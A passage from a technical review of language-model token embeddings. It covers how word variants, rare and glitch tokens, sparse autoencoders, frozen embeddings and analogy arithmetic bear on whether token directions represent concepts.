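Natural variants, which differ in spacing, capitals or a plural "s", aligned only half as well, with average cosines of about 0.4. This is partly because many pairs that look like variants aren't the same word. Schäfer and colleagues inspected 100 pairs that differed only by a space and found that 53 had very similar meanings. The others included pairs like " he" and the "he" in "breathe", and fragments too short to have a clear meaning. If the unrelated pairs all had cosines near zero, an overall average of 0.4 would imply an average of about 0.75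 for the genuine variants. This is an upper estimate because unrelated pairs may also have somewhat positive cosines.

### What keeps variants apart

Even genuine variants of a word tend to appear in different contexts. "Run" often begins a command or a heading, while "run" without a leading space may be part of "overrun" or the name of a function. If their embeddings were identical, the model could not use these differences.

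Schäfer and colleagues measured how useful the differences are by merging natural variants into single tokens. For a fair comparison, they added up the variants' probabilities in the unmerged model, so neither model had to predict the exact form. The table reports perplexity, a measure of prediction error (lower is better). Only numbers in the same row are comparable.

| Difference ignored | Separate tokens | Merged | Merged, plus a form vector |
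|---|---|---|---|
| Spaces | 21.80 | 22.14 | 21.92 |
| Capitals | 21.50 | 21.87 | 21.45 |
| Plural "s" | 21.56 | 21.82 | 21.59 |
| All three | 20.99 | 22.08 | 21.15 |

Merging made predictions worse in every case, by about as much as removing 5–10% of the training data. For the last column, Schäfer and colleagues added a learned vector to the input whenever the original token was not in its basic form, using the same vector for every capitalised word, for example. This reversed most of the decline. When they ignored all three differences and used three such vectors, predictions were still significantly worse than with separate tokens, so not every pair of variants differs in the same way.

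Land and Meister's tokeniser uses one special token to mark word boundaries and two more to indicate capitals, so "run", " run" and "Run" can share a vocabulary entry without losing information about their form. In English, this lowered the prediction loss of a 298-million-parameter model with byte-pair encoding from 0.8853 to 0.8793 bits per byte. It also helped in Russian, but not in Korean. The experiment doesn't show whether the gain came from sharing embeddings or from marking word boundaries explicitly.

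Capitals affect attention as well as predictions of the next few words. Dillitzer, Sohn and colleagues (2026), in *Attention is Case-Sensitive*, wrote the key words of a text in capitals and the rest in lower case. The key words then received more attention in all seven of the ordinary language models they tested. This shows that models respond to capitalisation, but it is limited evidence about embeddings because capitals often make the tokeniser split a word into different pieces.

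Output embeddings have to distinguish variants that differ only in a leading space. After "went for a", " run" is a likely next token and "run" is not, while after an opening bracket "run" is more likely than " run". By the softmax formula, the difference between their output embeddings must therefore have very different dot products with the two hidden states. The same is true of " walk" and "walk", so a single direction for "a space comes next" could distinguish the variants of thousands of words.

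Llama 3.1's output embeddings show signs of such a direction. *The Direction of Ignorance* (2026) plotted them along the two directions in which they vary most. Tokens with a leading space lay mostly on one arm of the plot and tokens without one on another. In the 8B model, pairs such as " red" and "red" or " house" and "house" were split across opposite arms. The separation was clearer in the larger models, up to 405B. Tokens on opposite arms can still have a high cosine, because the plot shows only two of the 8B model's 4,096 dimensions.

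### Word, form and remainder

These findings suggest a simple way to split an embedding into three parts:

embedding = word part + form part + remainder

All variants of "run" have the same word part, and all tokens with the same spacing and capitalization have the same form part. The remainder is specific to each token. It reflects the ways only that token is used and includes whatever is left of its random starting vector.

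For example, suppose every embedding has length 1 and its parts are perpendicular, with squared lengths of 0.50, 0.02 and 0.48. The cosine between two tokens is then the total squared length of the parts they share. For " cat" and " dog", suppose the word parts are related and have a cosine of 0.3.

| Tokens | What they share | Cosine |
|---|---|---|
| " run" and "run" | word part | 0.50 |
| " run" and " walk" | form part | 0.02 |
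| "run" and " walk" | nothing | 0 |
| " cat" and " dog" | form part and some of the word part | 0.02 + 0.3 × 0.50 = 0.17 |

In the example, variants have a much higher cosine than tokens with related meanings, which matches Guha's observation. The form part has to be small in a model with nearly orthogonal embeddings, because a large share of the vocabulary has a leading space, and a form part of 0.2 would give a huge number of unrelated pairs a cosine of 0.2. That can't be the case for the input embeddings of Llama 3.1 8B, where the mean cosine plus two standard deviations is only 0.055. The word part can be larger because few tokens share it.

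The example is consistent with Guha's hubs if one variant has an unusually small remainder. Suppose the word part makes up 0.8 of the squared length of " run" and 0.5 of the squared length of each other variant. The others then have a cosine of √(0.8 × 0.5) = 0.63 with " run" and 0.50 with each other, so " run" is the nearest neighbour of all of them. The most frequent form is the most likely to be the hub, because frequent tokens aligned best in the duplication experiment.

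Subtracting "run" from " run" removes the word part and leaves the difference between the two forms, plus the difference between the two remainders. In the example, the form difference has a squared length of 0.04 and the remainders contribute 0.96, so the offset from "run" to " run" has a cosine of 0.04 with the offset from "walk" to " walk". Averaging the offsets of 100 words reduces the contribution of the remainders to 0.0096, and the average has a cosine of 0.90 with the true form difference. A form offset can therefore be consistent across the vocabulary but hard to detect from a single pair.

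*Temporal and Aspectual Entailment* (2019) found offsets of this kind for verb endings. It averaged the difference between basic and inflected forms over a random sample of verbs, then used the average to predict the inflected forms of other verbs. For most types of word vector, though not word2vec, this worked better than a small neural network trained for the same task. For ELMo and BERT, the offsets varied considerably between samples of verbs, as they would if the remainders were large.

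Feucht, Wallace and Bau (2025), in *Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces*, showed a similar result for hidden states in Llama 2 7B, where "coding" minus "code" plus "dance" can give "dancing". They first transformed the hidden states with the weights of attention heads that copy tokens literally, which picks out information about a word's form. So their result doesn't show that the same arithmetic works on the rows of E.

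Some researchers have built the split into the model. *Probabilistic Modelling of Morphologically Rich Languages* (2015) made each word's vector the sum of vectors for its meaningful parts, such as stems and endings, plus a vector for the exact word. This last vector serves the same purpose as the remainder, allowing for words whose meaning isn't the sum of their parts. *UniCase* (2020) added a vector for capitalisation to a vector for the lower-case word. Rabe's model adds vectors for a token's first 16 bytes to its ordinary embedding, so tokens with similar spelling overlap from the start.

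An ordinary model has no such rule, and nobody seems to have measured how much of its learned embeddings the three parts explain. The experiment with merged tokens shows that a model can work almost as well with shared word parts and a few form vectors. This makes the split plausible but doesn't prove that ordinary models learn it.

### A few close neighbours among 128,000 tokens

Token embeddings can be nearly orthogonal overall even though variants of the same word have high cosines, because each token has few variants. Suppose a token in a vocabulary of 128,000 has eight variants, each with a cosine of 0.5 with it. They raise its average cosine with all other tokens by 8 × 0.5 / 128,000, or about 0.00003.

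These variants don't affect the spread of the cosines much either. At a width of 4,096, adding eight such variants to otherwise random vectors raises the standard deviation from 0.0156 to 0.0161. Guha's statistic, the mean plus two standard deviations, rises from 0.031 to 0.032, still far below the 0.055 of Llama 3.1 8B. So most of the gap between trained and random embeddings must come from many weaker overlaps.

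Variants and inflected forms can account for the highest cosines, such as 0.4 or 0.5, but not for most of the pairs just over the threshold. Guha attributes much of the upper tail to clusters of these forms. If 2.3% of pairs lie above the threshold, though, a typical token forms such pairs with about 2,900 others, and eight or even 50 relatives are a tiny part of that group.

### Rare and untrained tokens

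Two tokens can also have a high cosine because the model has learned very little about either of them. Developers often train the tokeniser and the model on different text, so a string can be common enough in the tokeniser's text to become a token but hardly occur in the model's. *Fishing for Magikarp* (Land and Bartolo, 2024) calls such tokens under-trained, or untrained if there is clear evidence that they never occurred in the model's training data. Many cause garbled or invented output when they appear in a prompt, so people also call them glitch tokens. The paper's title refers to a famous example, " SolidGoldMagikarp".

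Untrained tokens tend to end up close together in an output matrix or a tied matrix. If a token is never the correct answer, the gradient only pushes its vector slightly away from the hidden states. Untrained tokens all have similarly tiny probabilities, so they receive nearly the same pushes, which Adam magnifies. The formula for shared movement also applies to them, so unrelated strings can have a high cosine because of the contexts in which they *don't* occur.

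In an untied input matrix, the rows of untrained tokens instead shrink towards zero but keep their random directions. Subtracting the vocabulary mean then leaves them all close to minus the mean, so their centred cosines are close to 1. For example, the rows (0.000001, 0) and (0, 0.000001) have a raw cosine of 0, but if the mean is (0.3, 0.4), both are almost exactly (−0.3, −0.4) after centring. This similarity comes entirely from centring, so it is worth checking the lengths of the original embeddings before interpreting a cluster of odd tokens.

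*Glitch Tokens in Large Language Models* (Li and colleagues, 2024) found that glitch tokens tend to cluster and, based on this, introduced GlitchHunter, a detector that links tokens with similar embeddings into a graph and searches it for suspicious groups. Across eight models, GlitchHunter found about 63% of the glitch tokens on average. The rest may lie outside the clusters or in clusters the search missed.

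Unexpected clusters can also have causes other than rarity. Miyashita found groups of ethically problematic words in the output matrix of Qwen 2.5 1.5B, along directions with large singular values, and attributes them to text in which the words appeared together so often that it strongly affected the matrix.

Under-training can also hide the similarity between variants. As Land and Meister note, the less common form of an everyday word may get as few updates as a rare string. Its embedding may then be closer to those of other rare tokens than to that of the word's common form. A low cosine between two variants is therefore good evidence that the model uses them differently only if both occurred often in training.

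## Does a single token's direction stand for a concept?

A single token's direction generally doesn't stand for a concept. It identifies the token, and it usually mixes information about several concepts with information about spelling and usage. Near-orthogonality isn't evidence that the directions represent concepts, since random vectors are nearly orthogonal too. Output embeddings are the best candidates because each one raises its own token's score, but a direction that makes a model produce the word " run" doesn't necessarily represent the idea of running.

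### The argument from near-orthogonality

The case for reading tokens as concepts goes like this:

1. Many tokens are whole words.
2. Words name concepts.
3. The vectors of different tokens are nearly orthogonal.
4. Models seem to represent features as nearly orthogonal directions.
5. Therefore each token's vector is a feature, namely the concept that its word names.

Guha argues that token embeddings and features are both directions in the same space, and that they share a limited supply of nearly orthogonal directions. Guha suggests only that embeddings "lean toward" feature directions, and doesn't conclude that the two are the same.

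We can't conclude that a token's direction stands for a concept just because token embeddings are nearly orthogonal. Even if all features are nearly orthogonal directions, other things can be too. An untrained model has no concepts, yet its embeddings are usually closer to orthogonal than at any later point in training.

Suppose we shuffled the rows of E, so that " banana" got the vector of " run", " seven" got the vector of " banana", and so on through the vocabulary. The distribution of angles would not change, but the model would produce nonsense. So we can't learn from that distribution what any particular vector means.

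According to the philosophical essay *Epistemology of Generative AI* (2026), near-orthogonality lets a space hold a vast number of semantically independent directions. The essay's other claim, that semantic content lies in the learned departures from orthogonality, is more convincing.

Two tokens can share a concept and still have nearly orthogonal vectors. Suppose each token's vector is the sum of 25 perpendicular concept vectors of equal length. Its cosine with each of them is 1/√25 = 0.2. If two tokens share one of their 25 concepts, the cosine between the tokens is only 1/25 = 0.04, an angle of 87.7 degrees. A vocabulary whose vectors each mix many concepts can therefore look almost as orthogonal as one whose vectors each represent a single concept. Anyone who knew the shared concept's direction could still detect it easily in either token, because a cosine of 0.2 is almost 13 standard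 deviations above the average for random vectors in 4,096 dimensions.

### Tokens that aren't words

The first premise holds best for common English words. In *How Much Semantic Information is Available in Large Language Model Tokens?*, Haslett and Cai (2025) collected frequent words from 41 languages and split them with the tokenisers of GPT-2, GPT-4 and GPT-4o. About a third of the English words consisted of several tokens. In each of the other 40 languages, most words did with all three tokenisers.

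The share of single-token words is far lower in a full dictionary. In *Frame Representation Hypothesis*, Valois, Souza and colleagues (2024) used the Open Multilingual WordNet, a database that groups words from many languages by meaning. For most models, fewer than 1% of its entries are single tokens.

Word fragments can carry some meaning. "Baton" and "bathe" both begin with the GPT-4 token " bat", and Haslett and Cai tested whether such pairs tend to be related. They measured similarity with separate word vectors, not with a language model's embeddings. On average, words that share a token were more similar than random pairs, and more similar than pairs that share the same number of consecutive letters, such as "baton" and "glutton".

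This statistical tendency may help a model guess at an unfamiliar word, but it doesn't mean that each token stands for one concept. The French word "lapin" (rabbit) splits into "lap" and "in", and "canard" (duck) into "can" and "ard". In Arabic, some GPT-4 tokens contain only a space and the first byte of a letter, and 63% of the Arabic words in the sample begin with the same byte. The vector of such a token can't represent a concept that those words share.

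### Words that don't match concepts

Even a token that is a whole word may stand for several concepts. The token " monitor" can mean a screen or the act of watching, and both senses share one input embedding.

One concept can also have many tokens. WordNet groups "car", "automobile" and "auto" together and links the group to the Spanish "coche". Several of these words also have separate tokens for versions with a capital letter or a leading space. If each token's vector stood for its own concept, a model would have separate concepts for " car", "Car" and " automobile", and none for the meaning they share.

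Embeddings also contain information about spelling, not just concepts. *Mapping the semantic void*, an online post about GPT-J (a 6-billion-parameter model), describes 26 directions in its embedding space, one for each letter of the alphabet. The direction with the highest cosine similarity to a token's embedding matched the token's first letter 98% of the time. So the embeddings of " rabbit" and " run" overlap a little because both tokens start with "r". Subtracting a letter's direction from a token's embedding also changed GPT-J's answers to prompts, so the model uses this information.

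### The Frame Representation Hypothesis

Valois and colleagues respond to these problems by building concepts from words instead of tokens. They represent a word as the sequence of its tokens' output embeddings, which they call a frame. A concept is a kind of average over the frames of words that share it. The order matters because, in Gemma 2, "ad" followed by "mit" spells "admit", while "mit" followed by "ad" spells "mitad", the Spanish word for half. A plain average of the two token vectors would be the same for both words.

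Their starting point is a formula for the output embedding of a single token t:

u_t − ū = a₁s₁ + a₂s₂ + a₃s₃ + …

Here ū is the mean output embedding, each s is the vector of a concept, and each a is the amount of that concept in the token. On this account, a token's vector is a mixture of concepts, so a single token is not enough to estimate one concept's vector. That estimate can come from averaging the vectors of tokens that share the concept.

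Valois and colleagues support the use of frames with the finding that over 99% of words have linearly independent token vectors, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others. This is weak evidence that models treat words as frames, because any handful of random vectors in thousands of dimensions is also linearly independent.

Their way of comparing words has a more serious weakness. The method whitens the token vectors and scales them to length 1, then adds up the similarities between tokens in the same position, stopping at the end of the shorter word. It divides the sum by √(k₁k₂), where k₁ and k₂ are the numbers of tokens in the two words. Suppose "meatless" splits into "meat" and "less", and "meatball" into "meat" and "ball". Both then have a similarity of 1/√2 ≈ 0.71 to "meat", even though "less" reverses the meaning.

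The frames can still be useful. Valois and colleagues use them to choose among a model's most likely next tokens. For example, if the candidates after "I like" are " beef", " football" and " fruits", the concept *vegetarian* should favour " fruits". They applied the method to Llama 3.1, Gemma 2 and Phi 3 models. Because the method uses whole sets of words, any success is evidence for concept directions built from many tokens, not from one.

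### The tokens nearest to a random direction

If most directions in embedding space stood for concepts, the tokens closest to a random direction should have something in common. In *Sam Marks's Shortform*, a collection of informal research notes, Marks tested this on GPT-2-large by drawing random vectors and listing the ten tokens with the highest cosine similarity to each.

Most of the lists were a jumble. One included "Columb", "1900", "female" and "alt", and the cosine between " female" and " alt" was only 0.06. In perhaps 20% of the lists, many of the ten tokens had something in common. Marks gives the example of a list with "determines", "distinguishes", "consists" and "operates", all verbs in the third person singular.

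The tokens nearest a random vector are a jumble because the embedding space has so many dimensions. GPT-2-large has a width of 1,280, so even the closest of its 50,257 tokens should have a cosine of only about 0.12 with a random vector, an angle of 83 degrees. The nearest tokens are thus only slightly less perpendicular to the vector than the rest. Marks suggests that tokens with related meanings vary too much in their cosines with a random vector to reach the top of the list together, but adds that this explanation could be badly wrong.

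Two tokens are likely to both rank among the ten closest to a random vector only if their embeddings are very similar. Suppose one token's cosine with the random vector is four standard deviations above zero. A related token whose cosine with the first is 0.1 will be, on average, only 0.4 standard deviations above zero, and the top ten requires about 3.5.

Marks's observation is mainly useful as a warning about naming directions by their nearest tokens, as researchers often do. On Marks's rough figure, about one random direction in five would get a plausible name this way. Because the vectors were random, the observation doesn't directly test whether tokens' own directions stand for concepts.

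Some tokens also appear in such lists for reasons unrelated to meaning. McCormick (2025) found that the closest matches to vectors in GPT-2 were often all very frequent tokens or all very rare ones, and filtered these out. *Explaining SolidGoldMagikarp by looking at it from random*, a LessWrong post, counted how often each of GPT-J's tokens appeared in three million random samples. The counts ranged from 0 to 1,760, compared with 16 to 146 when random vectors replaced the embeddings.

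### Are the neighbourhoods of tokens smooth?

A token could still stand for a concept if it were the centre of a region in which meaning changed gradually between nearby vectors. This works best if the embeddings lie on a manifold, a space that looks flat from close up, as the Earth's surface does. *Token embeddings violate the manifold hypothesis* (Robinson, Dey and Chiang, 2025) tests whether they do.

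The test counts the tokens within a given distance of a chosen token and measures how that count grows with distance. On a flat sheet, doubling the distance quadruples the count, while in a solid it multiplies the count by eight. The count grows as the distance to the power of the dimension, so plotting the logarithm of the count against the logarithm of the distance gives a straight line whose slope is the dimension. If the slope changes significantly within a short range, the test rejects the manifold hypothesis for that token.

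Robinson and colleagues also tested a looser hypothesis, under which the slope may fall with distance but not rise. A cable has this property because it looks three-dimensional up close and one-dimensional from far away. Mathematicians call the general structure a fibre bundle. The table gives the number of tokens for which the tests rejected each hypothesis at a significance threshold of 0.001.

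| Model | Tokens | Manifold rejected | Share of tokens | Fibre bundle rejected (short, long distances) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 50,257 | 68 | 0.14% | 12, 7 |
| Llemma 7B | 32,016 | 33 | 0.10% | 0, 1 |
| Mistral 7B | 32,016 | 40 | 0.12% | 1, 2 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 50,254 | 54 | 0.11% | 0, 0 |

The test rejects smoothness for about one token in a thousand, a rate Robinson and colleagues describe as frequent. An uncorrected threshold of 0.001 would produce nearly as many rejections by chance, about 50 in GPT-2 and 32 in Mistral. But Robinson and colleagues state that their p-values account for multiple testing, and the smallest in each model is below one in a million, so at least some of the irregularities are real. A single real irregularity refutes the claim that the embeddings form a smooth manifold everywhere. The test is inconclusive for the other tokens, because failing to reject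 smoothness doesn't establish it.

The estimated dimension also varies widely between tokens. At short distances in GPT-2, it is 20 or less for a quarter of the tokens and 531 or more for another quarter. Robinson and colleagues take this variation as further evidence against a single manifold.

Many of the irregular tokens are the same kinds that raise problems for the first two premises. In Pythia, nearly all are fragments or short strings that mean little alone. Others have several meanings or uses, such as "monitor" and "affect", or form part of an ambiguous word, as "aunder" does in "launder". Robinson and colleagues chose these examples after seeing the results, and many ordinary words also have several senses, so the examples only suggest why these tokens are irregular. They also predict that prompts with irregular tokens will give less stable answers, but leave testing this to future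 work.

Lee, Weber and colleagues (2025), in *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings*, conclude that embeddings lie on a manifold with fewer dimensions than the full space. This seems to conflict with the previous result, but both can be true, since embeddings can be low-dimensional in most places without being smooth around every token. Lee, Weber and colleagues also found that tokens with a low local dimension often have neighbours with related meanings, while tokens with a high local dimension do not.

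### Sparse autoencoders and random vectors

Researchers can also use an algorithm to find features instead of assuming that each token is one. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns a large dictionary of directions and reconstructs each vector as a sum of only a few of them. The learned directions often seem to have clear meanings, so many researchers treat them as candidate features.

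In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on GloVe word vectors, on the embedding matrices of Pythia models and on random vectors with the same mean and variance. If word vectors are sums of a few shared features, an autoencoder should need fewer directions to reconstruct them than to reconstruct random vectors. The GloVe vectors did need fewer, but the difference was smaller than for artificial data generated from sparse features.

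The experiment used a single random seed, and GloVe vectors aren't transformer embeddings. The small advantage could mean that the word vectors are dense mixtures that no small set of directions can capture. It could also mean that every token is a separate feature unrelated to the others, since an autoencoder would then find little more structure in the vectors than in random ones. Sparse autoencoders therefore don't establish whether single tokens are features.

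In the same paper's main experiment, Heap and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on the hidden states of Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on versions of the same models with random weights. A language model then wrote a description of each learned direction, and each direction's score measured how well its description predicted where the direction was active. In the larger models, directions from the random versions scored about as well as those from the trained ones.

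These scores seem to result from each token having the same vector every time it occurs. In a control, Heap and colleagues gave a token a new random embedding at each occurrence, and the scores fell to about chance. When each token has a fixed random vector, an autoencoder can find directions that respond to a single token, and these are easy to describe. One direction in an untrained Pythia 6.9B was active on the word "papers" in all the top examples. Its description included the fact that the word often refers to academic papers and court documents. That information came from the model that wrote the description, because the untrained model had learned nothing about papers.

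Heap and colleagues then measured how widely each direction's activity was spread over different tokens. In random models, directions mostly responded to one or a few tokens at every depth. In trained models, the spread grew in later layers, and some directions responded to many different tokens with a common theme. One direction in the trained Pythia 6.9B responded to "Development" and "Authority" in texts about economic development. Because single-token directions can exist without any learning, a direction that groups many tokens by meaning is better evidence of a concept.

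### Models with meaningless input embeddings

Language models can work with fixed, meaningless input embeddings, which suggests that input embeddings don't have to represent concepts. Andrey Bochkov has trained several such models. The first, in *Emergent Semantics Beyond Token Embeddings* (Bochkov, 2025), used pictures of each token's letters, turned into vectors and then frozen. He trained the rest of each model normally, including the output matrix.

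The models with frozen inputs learned about as well as those with trainable ones, judging by their loss curves. Bochkov also reports that a 0.5-billion-parameter frozen model scored 22.29% on MMLU, a set of four-option exam questions, while its trainable counterpart scored 11.37%. Both scores are below the 25% expected from guessing, so they are no evidence about reasoning. Bochkov proposes that the trainable model scored lower because trainable embeddings have to learn both the form and the meaning of tokens, and the two tasks interfere.

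Pictures of letters also carry some meaning, since words with a common stem look alike. A stricter version of the experiment used pictures of random noise instead. That model also learned, but 5 to 10 times more slowly.

*Language Models Without a Trainable Input Embedding Table* (Bochkov, 2026) then replaced the pictures with the token's ID in binary. Each of the 65,536 tokens had a 16-bit code, repeated to fill the model's 1,024 dimensions. Over three runs each, the average perplexity was 2.36 with these codes and 2.44 with learned embeddings. Runs of the same model differed by more than that, so neither was clearly better.

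Larger models were clearly less accurate with fixed codes than with learned inputs. *Do Language Models Need a Trainable Input Embedding Table?* (Bochkov, 2026) compared one model with learned inputs to four with fixed codes, each with 1.7 to 1.8 billion parameters and trained on 100 billion tokens. The fixed-code models differed in how they assigned or scaled the codes, and one had an extra layer to replace most of the missing parameters. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

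| Test | Learned inputs | Fixed codes (four models) | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag (choosing a plausible continuation) | 57.79 | 51.44–53.34 | 25 |
| PIQA (everyday physical reasoning) | 72.69 | 70.46–71.49 | 50 |
| LAMBADA (predicting the last word of a passage) | 47.72 | 42.29–44.52 | – |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 25.32 | 24.74–26.11 | 25 |

MMLU is again uninformative because every model scored close to chance. On the other three tests, the model with learned inputs scored highest, and more training didn't remove its advantage. On LAMBADA, its lead over the best fixed-code model grew from 1.5 points about halfway through training to 3.2 points at the end. On HellaSwag, it scored 54.24% at the halfway point, already higher than any fixed-code model's final score. Each configuration had only one run, but on HellaSwag and LAMBADA the model with learned inputs beat all four fixed-code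 models by large margins.

The binary codes weren't nearly orthogonal, either. Two typical 16-bit codes each have about eight ones and share about four of them, so their cosine is about 4/8 = 0.5. Repeating the code doesn't change the cosine. Centring brings the average cosine down to about 0, but the standard deviation is still about 0.25, more than ten times the random baseline at the larger models' width of 2,048. A language model can therefore work with input vectors that are neither meaningful nor nearly orthogonal, as long as each token has a different one.

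This shows that input embeddings don't have to represent concepts. Learned ones may still contain conceptual information, and the model with learned inputs scored better, which suggests that what they contain is useful. The experiments don't show how much meaning the output matrix has to contain, because all these models learned theirs.

### Producing a word and representing a concept

An output embedding more clearly has a definite role than an input embedding does. Token t's logit is the dot product of its output embedding u_t and the final hidden state h. So even with a random output matrix, a change to h of a given length raises that logit the most when it is in the direction of u_t.

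Raising the *probability* of the token is slightly different, because other tokens compete with it. The direction that increases ln P(t) fastest is:

u_t − Σ_s p_s u_s

The second term is the average of all output embeddings, weighted by the tokens' current probabilities. Suppose the model gives " walk" a probability of 0.9 and " run" a probability of 0.1. The best direction for " run" is then u_run − 0.9u_walk − 0.1u_run, which equals 0.9(u_run − u_walk). In another context, the likely alternatives to " run" would be different, so even making the model say " run" has no single best direction across all contexts, although the best direction always includes u_run.

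As a probe for the concept of running, u_run would be unreliable. " run" is a likely next token after "They went for a", but also after "Her tights had a" and "The gambler was on a lucky". The final hidden state needs a high dot product with u_run in all three contexts, so the probe would give false positives on the last two, which aren't about running. It would also miss "She finished the marathon in four", which is about running, because the next token is probably " hours" and the final hidden state should therefore have a low dot product with u_run.

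The difference between a token's direction and a concept is even clearer when the token is a fragment of a word. Valois and colleagues give "veg" and "etarian" as the parts of "vegetarian". The model uses the output embedding of "veg" to score that token as the start of "vegetarian", but also as the start of any other word whose first token is "veg", whatever that word means.

One could test this directly by collecting passages about running that don't use the word, along with passages that use " run" in other senses, and checking whether u_run separates the two groups. In a steering test, adding u_run should raise the logits of " jog" and " sprint" more than those of unrelated tokens with equally long output embeddings.

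A token's direction comes closest to standing for a concept when the token has one main sense and few synonyms, as " oxygen" does. The model receives the input embedding of " oxygen" when the word appears in the text, and the output embedding has a high dot product with the final hidden state when the model predicts that the word comes next. But when the text calls the gas "O2" or "it", the model doesn't receive that input embedding, and the output embedding's dot product need not be high.

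## Do directions built from several token embeddings work as concept vectors?

Directions built from several token embeddings generally work better as concept vectors than single token embeddings do. Projections onto such directions agree moderately well with human ratings, and moving a word's embedding along one changes how the model describes the word. These directions capture the contrast between two groups of words, such as words for kindness and words for cruelty, more reliably than they capture links between individual words, such as France and Paris.

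### What ten word pairs share

We could try to find a direction for gender by subtracting "king" from "queen", but the two words differ in other ways too. Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues point out in *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* that the pair also fits a change from k-words to q-words, or from one playing card to the next. *ICA Lens* (2026) used independent component analysis, which looks for statistically independent directions, to split each token embedding in Qwen 3.5 2B into components with readable labels. "King" and "queen" shared a component for royalty, and "queen" had a strong one for women. But "queen" also had a component for the letter Q, and "king" had one for the letter K.

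Using many pairs reduces the influence of such peculiarities, as it does for the offsets between word forms. Suppose ten pairs each give a difference of length 1, with a fifth of the squared length along the concept's direction and the rest peculiar to the pair and perpendicular to everything else. A single difference then has a cosine of √0.2 ≈ 0.45 with the concept's direction.

Now add up all ten differences. The shared parts point the same way, so their lengths add up to 10 × 0.447 = 4.47. The peculiar parts are perpendicular to each other, so only their squared lengths add up, to 10 × 0.8 = 8, which gives a length of √8 = 2.83. The cosine between the sum and the concept's direction is:

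4.47 / √(4.47² + 2.83²) = 0.85

Averaging the differences between paired embeddings gives the same direction as summing them. If the concept makes up a share s of each difference's squared length, the cosine between the average of N differences and the concept's direction is √(Ns / (1 + (N − 1)s)). With a share of 0.05, ten pairs give a cosine of 0.59. The share s is also the average cosine between two of the differences, so researchers can estimate it without knowing the concept's direction.

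Averaging keeps everything the pairs have in common, whether or not it belongs to the concept. If the first word of each pair is usually the more frequent one, the direction will partly measure frequency.

Averaging the differences between paired words also discards the pairing. The sum (queen − king) + (woman − man) equals (queen − man) + (woman − king), so matching the words differently gives the same average. The result is the difference between the averages of the two groups, though this is only approximately true if researchers first scale each difference to length 1. Losing the pairing matters for a relation like "capital of", but not for a contrast like kind and cruel.

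### Word analogies

In 2013, Mikolov and colleagues tested word vectors by using their differences to complete analogies. For "man is to king as woman is to ...", they computed king − man + woman and found the word whose vector had the highest cosine similarity with the result.

The standard analogy test, such as finding "queen" from king − man + woman, doesn't allow the three given words as answers. When Linzen (2016) allowed them in *Issues in evaluating semantic spaces using word analogies*, the nearest vector belonged to the word in the position of "woman" in 93% of cases and to the word in the position of "king" in another 5%. Near-orthogonality makes such failures likely. If the three vectors are perpendicular and have length 1, king − man + woman has length √3 and a cosine of 0.58 with both "king" and "woman". "Queen" would need a cosine above 0.58 to be nearest, but even variants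 of the same word typically reach only 0.4 or 0.5 with each other in a language model's embeddings.

Excluding the question's words creates a different problem, because the right answer is often the starting word's nearest remaining neighbour. In one set of word2vec vectors, the standard method was right 60% of the time, but picking that neighbour without adding the difference was right 24% of the time. For plurals, picking the nearest neighbour was right 70% of the time, and moving in the opposite direction was still right 45% of the time.

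*Robustness and Reliability of Gender Bias Assessment in Word Embeddings* (2020) reports that the difference between "man" and "woman" solved 76% of the pairs in a plural category, although it presumably has little to do with plurals. For example, the top answer to "man is to apple as woman is to ..." was "apples".

Guha computed king − man + woman from a language model's token embeddings and listed the 40 nearest tokens, after removing any that contained "king", "woman" or "women". The list included "queen" and "girl", but "queen" wasn't first. Guha attributes this to vector arithmetic being imprecise and still considers the result evidence that the embeddings encode semantic relationships as directions.

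The analogy king − man + woman is weak evidence that such directions work as concept vectors. "Queen" could be on the list because it is close to "king", and "girl" because it is close to "woman". An easy check, based on Linzen's baselines, is to list the neighbours of king + woman without subtracting "man". If "queen" ranked just as high, the gender difference would have contributed nothing. A single analogy is too easy to pass as a version of the human-judgement test, and it depends too much on the peculiarities of three words.

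### Countries and capitals

In the online exercise *Mech Interp Puzzle 2*, Neel Nanda averaged the differences between the embeddings of several countries and their capitals, all single tokens, and tested the average on countries left out of it. The average explained 18.58% of the variance, compared with 0.25% for a random vector. If this is the average squared cosine, a typical cosine is about 0.43, and the one-fifth share in the ten-pair example is realistic.

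Nanda acknowledges that the figure should be close to 100% if the embeddings had the structure people attribute to word2vec. The measure also doesn't account for the lengths of the differences, which must be equal for true vector arithmetic.

Another problem is that the exercise compared the direction with a random vector, not with mismatched pairs such as France and Beijing. Fournier, Dupoux and Dunbar (2020) explain in *Analogies minus analogy test* that if all countries lie in one region of the space and all capitals in another, every difference between a country and a capital points roughly the same way, even when the pair is mismatched. The average difference then shows that countries and capitals are two distinct groups, but not that the embeddings contain the relation "capital of".

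To separate the two, Fournier and colleagues tested whether the differences between correctly paired words were more parallel than those between shuffled pairs, using 40 relations with 50 word pairs each. Their score was the area under the ROC curve, where 0.5 means that correct pairs are no more parallel than shuffled ones. The separation between groups explained part of the success of analogies, but several standard sets of word vectors also passed this stricter test. The same comparison on Nanda's countries would be easy to run and would show how much of the 18.58% depends on the correct pairing.

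Nanda's exercise also describes a direction for the number of characters in a token, found by linear regression over the vocabulary. Token length is easy to read from this direction, but it is hard to confirm by steering that a model uses it. One commenter had expected Pythia 70M to use it to place line breaks in fixed-width text, but removing the direction from the embeddings had little or no effect on the breaks, and adding it had no significant effect. Someone replied that changing the direction in another model strongly affected whether it ended lines after 80 characters. The first commenter wondered whether Pythia has several length directions, in which case removing one might not be enough.

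### Why differences line up at all

Levy and Goldberg's formula for word2vec explains why different pairs can share a difference. Subtracting one word's vector from another's cancels the constant and the context word's overall frequency, which leaves, for any context word c:

(queen − king) · c ≈ ln(P(c | queen) / P(c | king))

Suppose "her" is four times as likely to appear near "queen" as near "king", and four times as likely near "woman" as near "man". Then the vector differences queen − king and woman − man both have a dot product of ln 4 ≈ 1.39 with the context vector of "her". If the ratios also match for every other context word, the two differences must be nearly the same vector.

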